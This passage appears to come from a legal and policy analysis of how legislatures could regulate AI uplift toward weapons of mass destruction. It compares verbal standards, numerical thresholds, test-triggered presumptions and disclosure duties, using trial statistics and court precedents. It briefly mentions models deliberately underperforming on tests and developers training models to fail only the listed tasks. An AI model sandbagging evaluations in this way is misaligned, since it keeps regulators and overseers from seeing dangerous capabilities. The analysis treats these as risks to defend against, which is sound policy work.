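That change would not alter any of the three verdicts. The lower end of the interval is 0.74 for novices in the laboratory and, after the correction for odds, about 2.4 for novices at a computer. The experts had already failed without the change. If the threshold were 1.5, however, the experts would pass without the change and probably fail with it. To pass with it, they would need an interval no wider than about 1.5 to 2, and a small trial is rarely that precise. If the threshold were 3, the change would also make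 the novices at a computer fail, since their estimate is above 3 but the lower end of their interval is below it.

The stricter rule would make a bigger difference to future trials. For a trial to pass, its estimate would have to be at least:

2 × √(upper end ÷ lower end)

For a trial as precise as Active Site's pooled analysis, the required gain is 2 × √(2.62 ÷ 0.74), or about 3.8. For one as imprecise as its registered main outcome, it is about 6.6. In practice, the stricter rule would raise the threshold from a doubling to roughly a fourfold to sevenfold gain, with smaller trials needing larger gains. A legislature that wants this much certainty before imposing a heavy fine should also set a minimum trial size, because the rule would otherwise encourage small trials.

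### A word for courts to interpret

California, New York and Illinois have chosen the simplest design, a word such as "materially" with no number attached. Its main advantage is that a court can consider any kind of evidence, including transcripts, expert opinion and trials that nobody foresaw when the law was written. The closest precedent is *Nash*, in which the Supreme Court accepted that people can sometimes be punished for misjudging a matter of degree.

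A developer can exploit the word "material" by choosing a favorable comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam, a new language model, or a rival, Kimi K3. Fewer of the Beam group's plans scored above zero, and its best plan scored lower. The developer cited the small sample and an outlier, and concluded only that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. If most plans scored close to zero, that is some evidence for this conclusion. But comparing two models doesn't show how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with the web. A court would have to decide whether "material" means more help than a rival model gives, more than the web gives, or enough to produce a plan that works.

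The states' definition also combines two phrases, "expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute", that can lead to opposite conclusions. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. The model passed the 10% minimum the researchers set for expert-level instruction in all four weapon categories, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

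A legal threshold that uses the word "material" never needs updating, but the word's meaning may change over time. Once people are used to chatbots that answer difficult biology questions, a judge may see that help as ordinary and no longer call it material.

### A number

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators require review when the uplift ratio exceeds a set value. Gupta and colleagues have published the most complete numerical rule, which sets a minimum gain of 10% of the scale. Their scenarios cover only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties and the acquisition and smuggling of nuclear material. A numerical threshold is attractive because a developer can check its own result before release and an auditor can check it afterward.

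The threshold can also lead to specific action. After the radiological result, the model's developers trained it on examples aimed at the problem and updated their content filter. When tested again, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. But a developer could also train a model to do badly on the listed tasks while leaving its other dangerous skills intact. The regulator should therefore keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. It should also choose the tasks itself, since a developer could otherwise pick ones like the long virology problems, on which a doubling was impossible.

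A numerical threshold becomes outdated faster than a verbal one. Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to recalibrate their threshold values and scoring as models improve. If the baseline stays fixed at 2021, nearly every new model may eventually more than double it. The threshold would still identify dangerous models but no longer distinguish the most dangerous ones.

The nearest precedent is the Benzene case, which OSHA lost because it had not shown that the old limit left a significant risk. An AI agency would face a similar challenge if it chose a ratio of 2 without explaining why 1.9 was acceptable. Writing the number into the statute would avoid most of that dispute.

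### A presumption triggered by cheap tests

Under a rebuttable presumption, a model that scores above a set level on a quick test counts as dangerous unless its developer proves otherwise. Vaccaro and colleagues come close to this by proposing to predict uplift from test scores. Zhang and colleagues go further on the burden of proof, arguing that governments and developers should either show that released models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen the safeguards first.

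This design suits the companies' release schedules, because the safeguards can apply from the first day while a longer trial runs. The Frontier Model Forum has already listed abilities that could serve as triggers, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols or helping someone acquire materials much better than other resources can.

A developer could try to avoid the trigger by testing the model without useful software tools. The model might also score misleadingly low by deliberately underperforming, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can do in tests. A developer could also try to rebut the presumption with a trial too small to detect an effect. Requiring an equivalence test would prevent this, since a small trial usually fails one.

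Every leading developer will probably meet the trigger eventually, and would then have to run human trials or keep its safeguards on. If the trigger were "scores higher than experts on practical virology", Mythos Preview would already have met it, scoring 57% against the experts' 22% (*Section 2*). At Active Site's cost of $1.9 million, one trial would be about 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the state laws' heaviest duties, so the expense is tolerable.

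Securities law has a presumption of this kind. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors show that a company's shares traded in an efficient market, instead of proving that each of them had relied on a misleading statement. The company may then rebut the presumption with evidence. Uplift, like reliance, is much harder to prove than the facts that suggest it.

### A duty to test and publish

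A legislature could also require developers to measure uplift and publish the results, without setting a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues want every system card to give the scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, along with the uplift ratio and its confidence interval. Nobody would have to agree on a number first, and the results would help legislators choose one later. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found a human uplift trial at only one of seven developers, so the requirement would produce evidence that mostly doesn't exist yet.

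The state laws already require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a summary can leave out most of what an outsider needs. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, four gave no figures from which to calculate a ratio, four did not state how many people took part, and only one made its data available. A developer under a vague duty could comply with a report that has the same omissions. It could also run five trials and publish only the most reassuring one, unless the law required it to register each trial before starting.

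Disclosure stays current because every new model brings new results, but readers can compare those results over time only if the developer keeps some tasks the same. The approach resembles securities regulation, in which a company may sell a risky investment as long as it doesn't mislead buyers about the risk. *Matrixx* would help a state argue that a developer can't omit a worrying result just because it wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is seriously limited, though, because an investor who reads about a risk can decline to buy the shares, while people whom a biological attack would hurt can't protect themselves by reading a system card.
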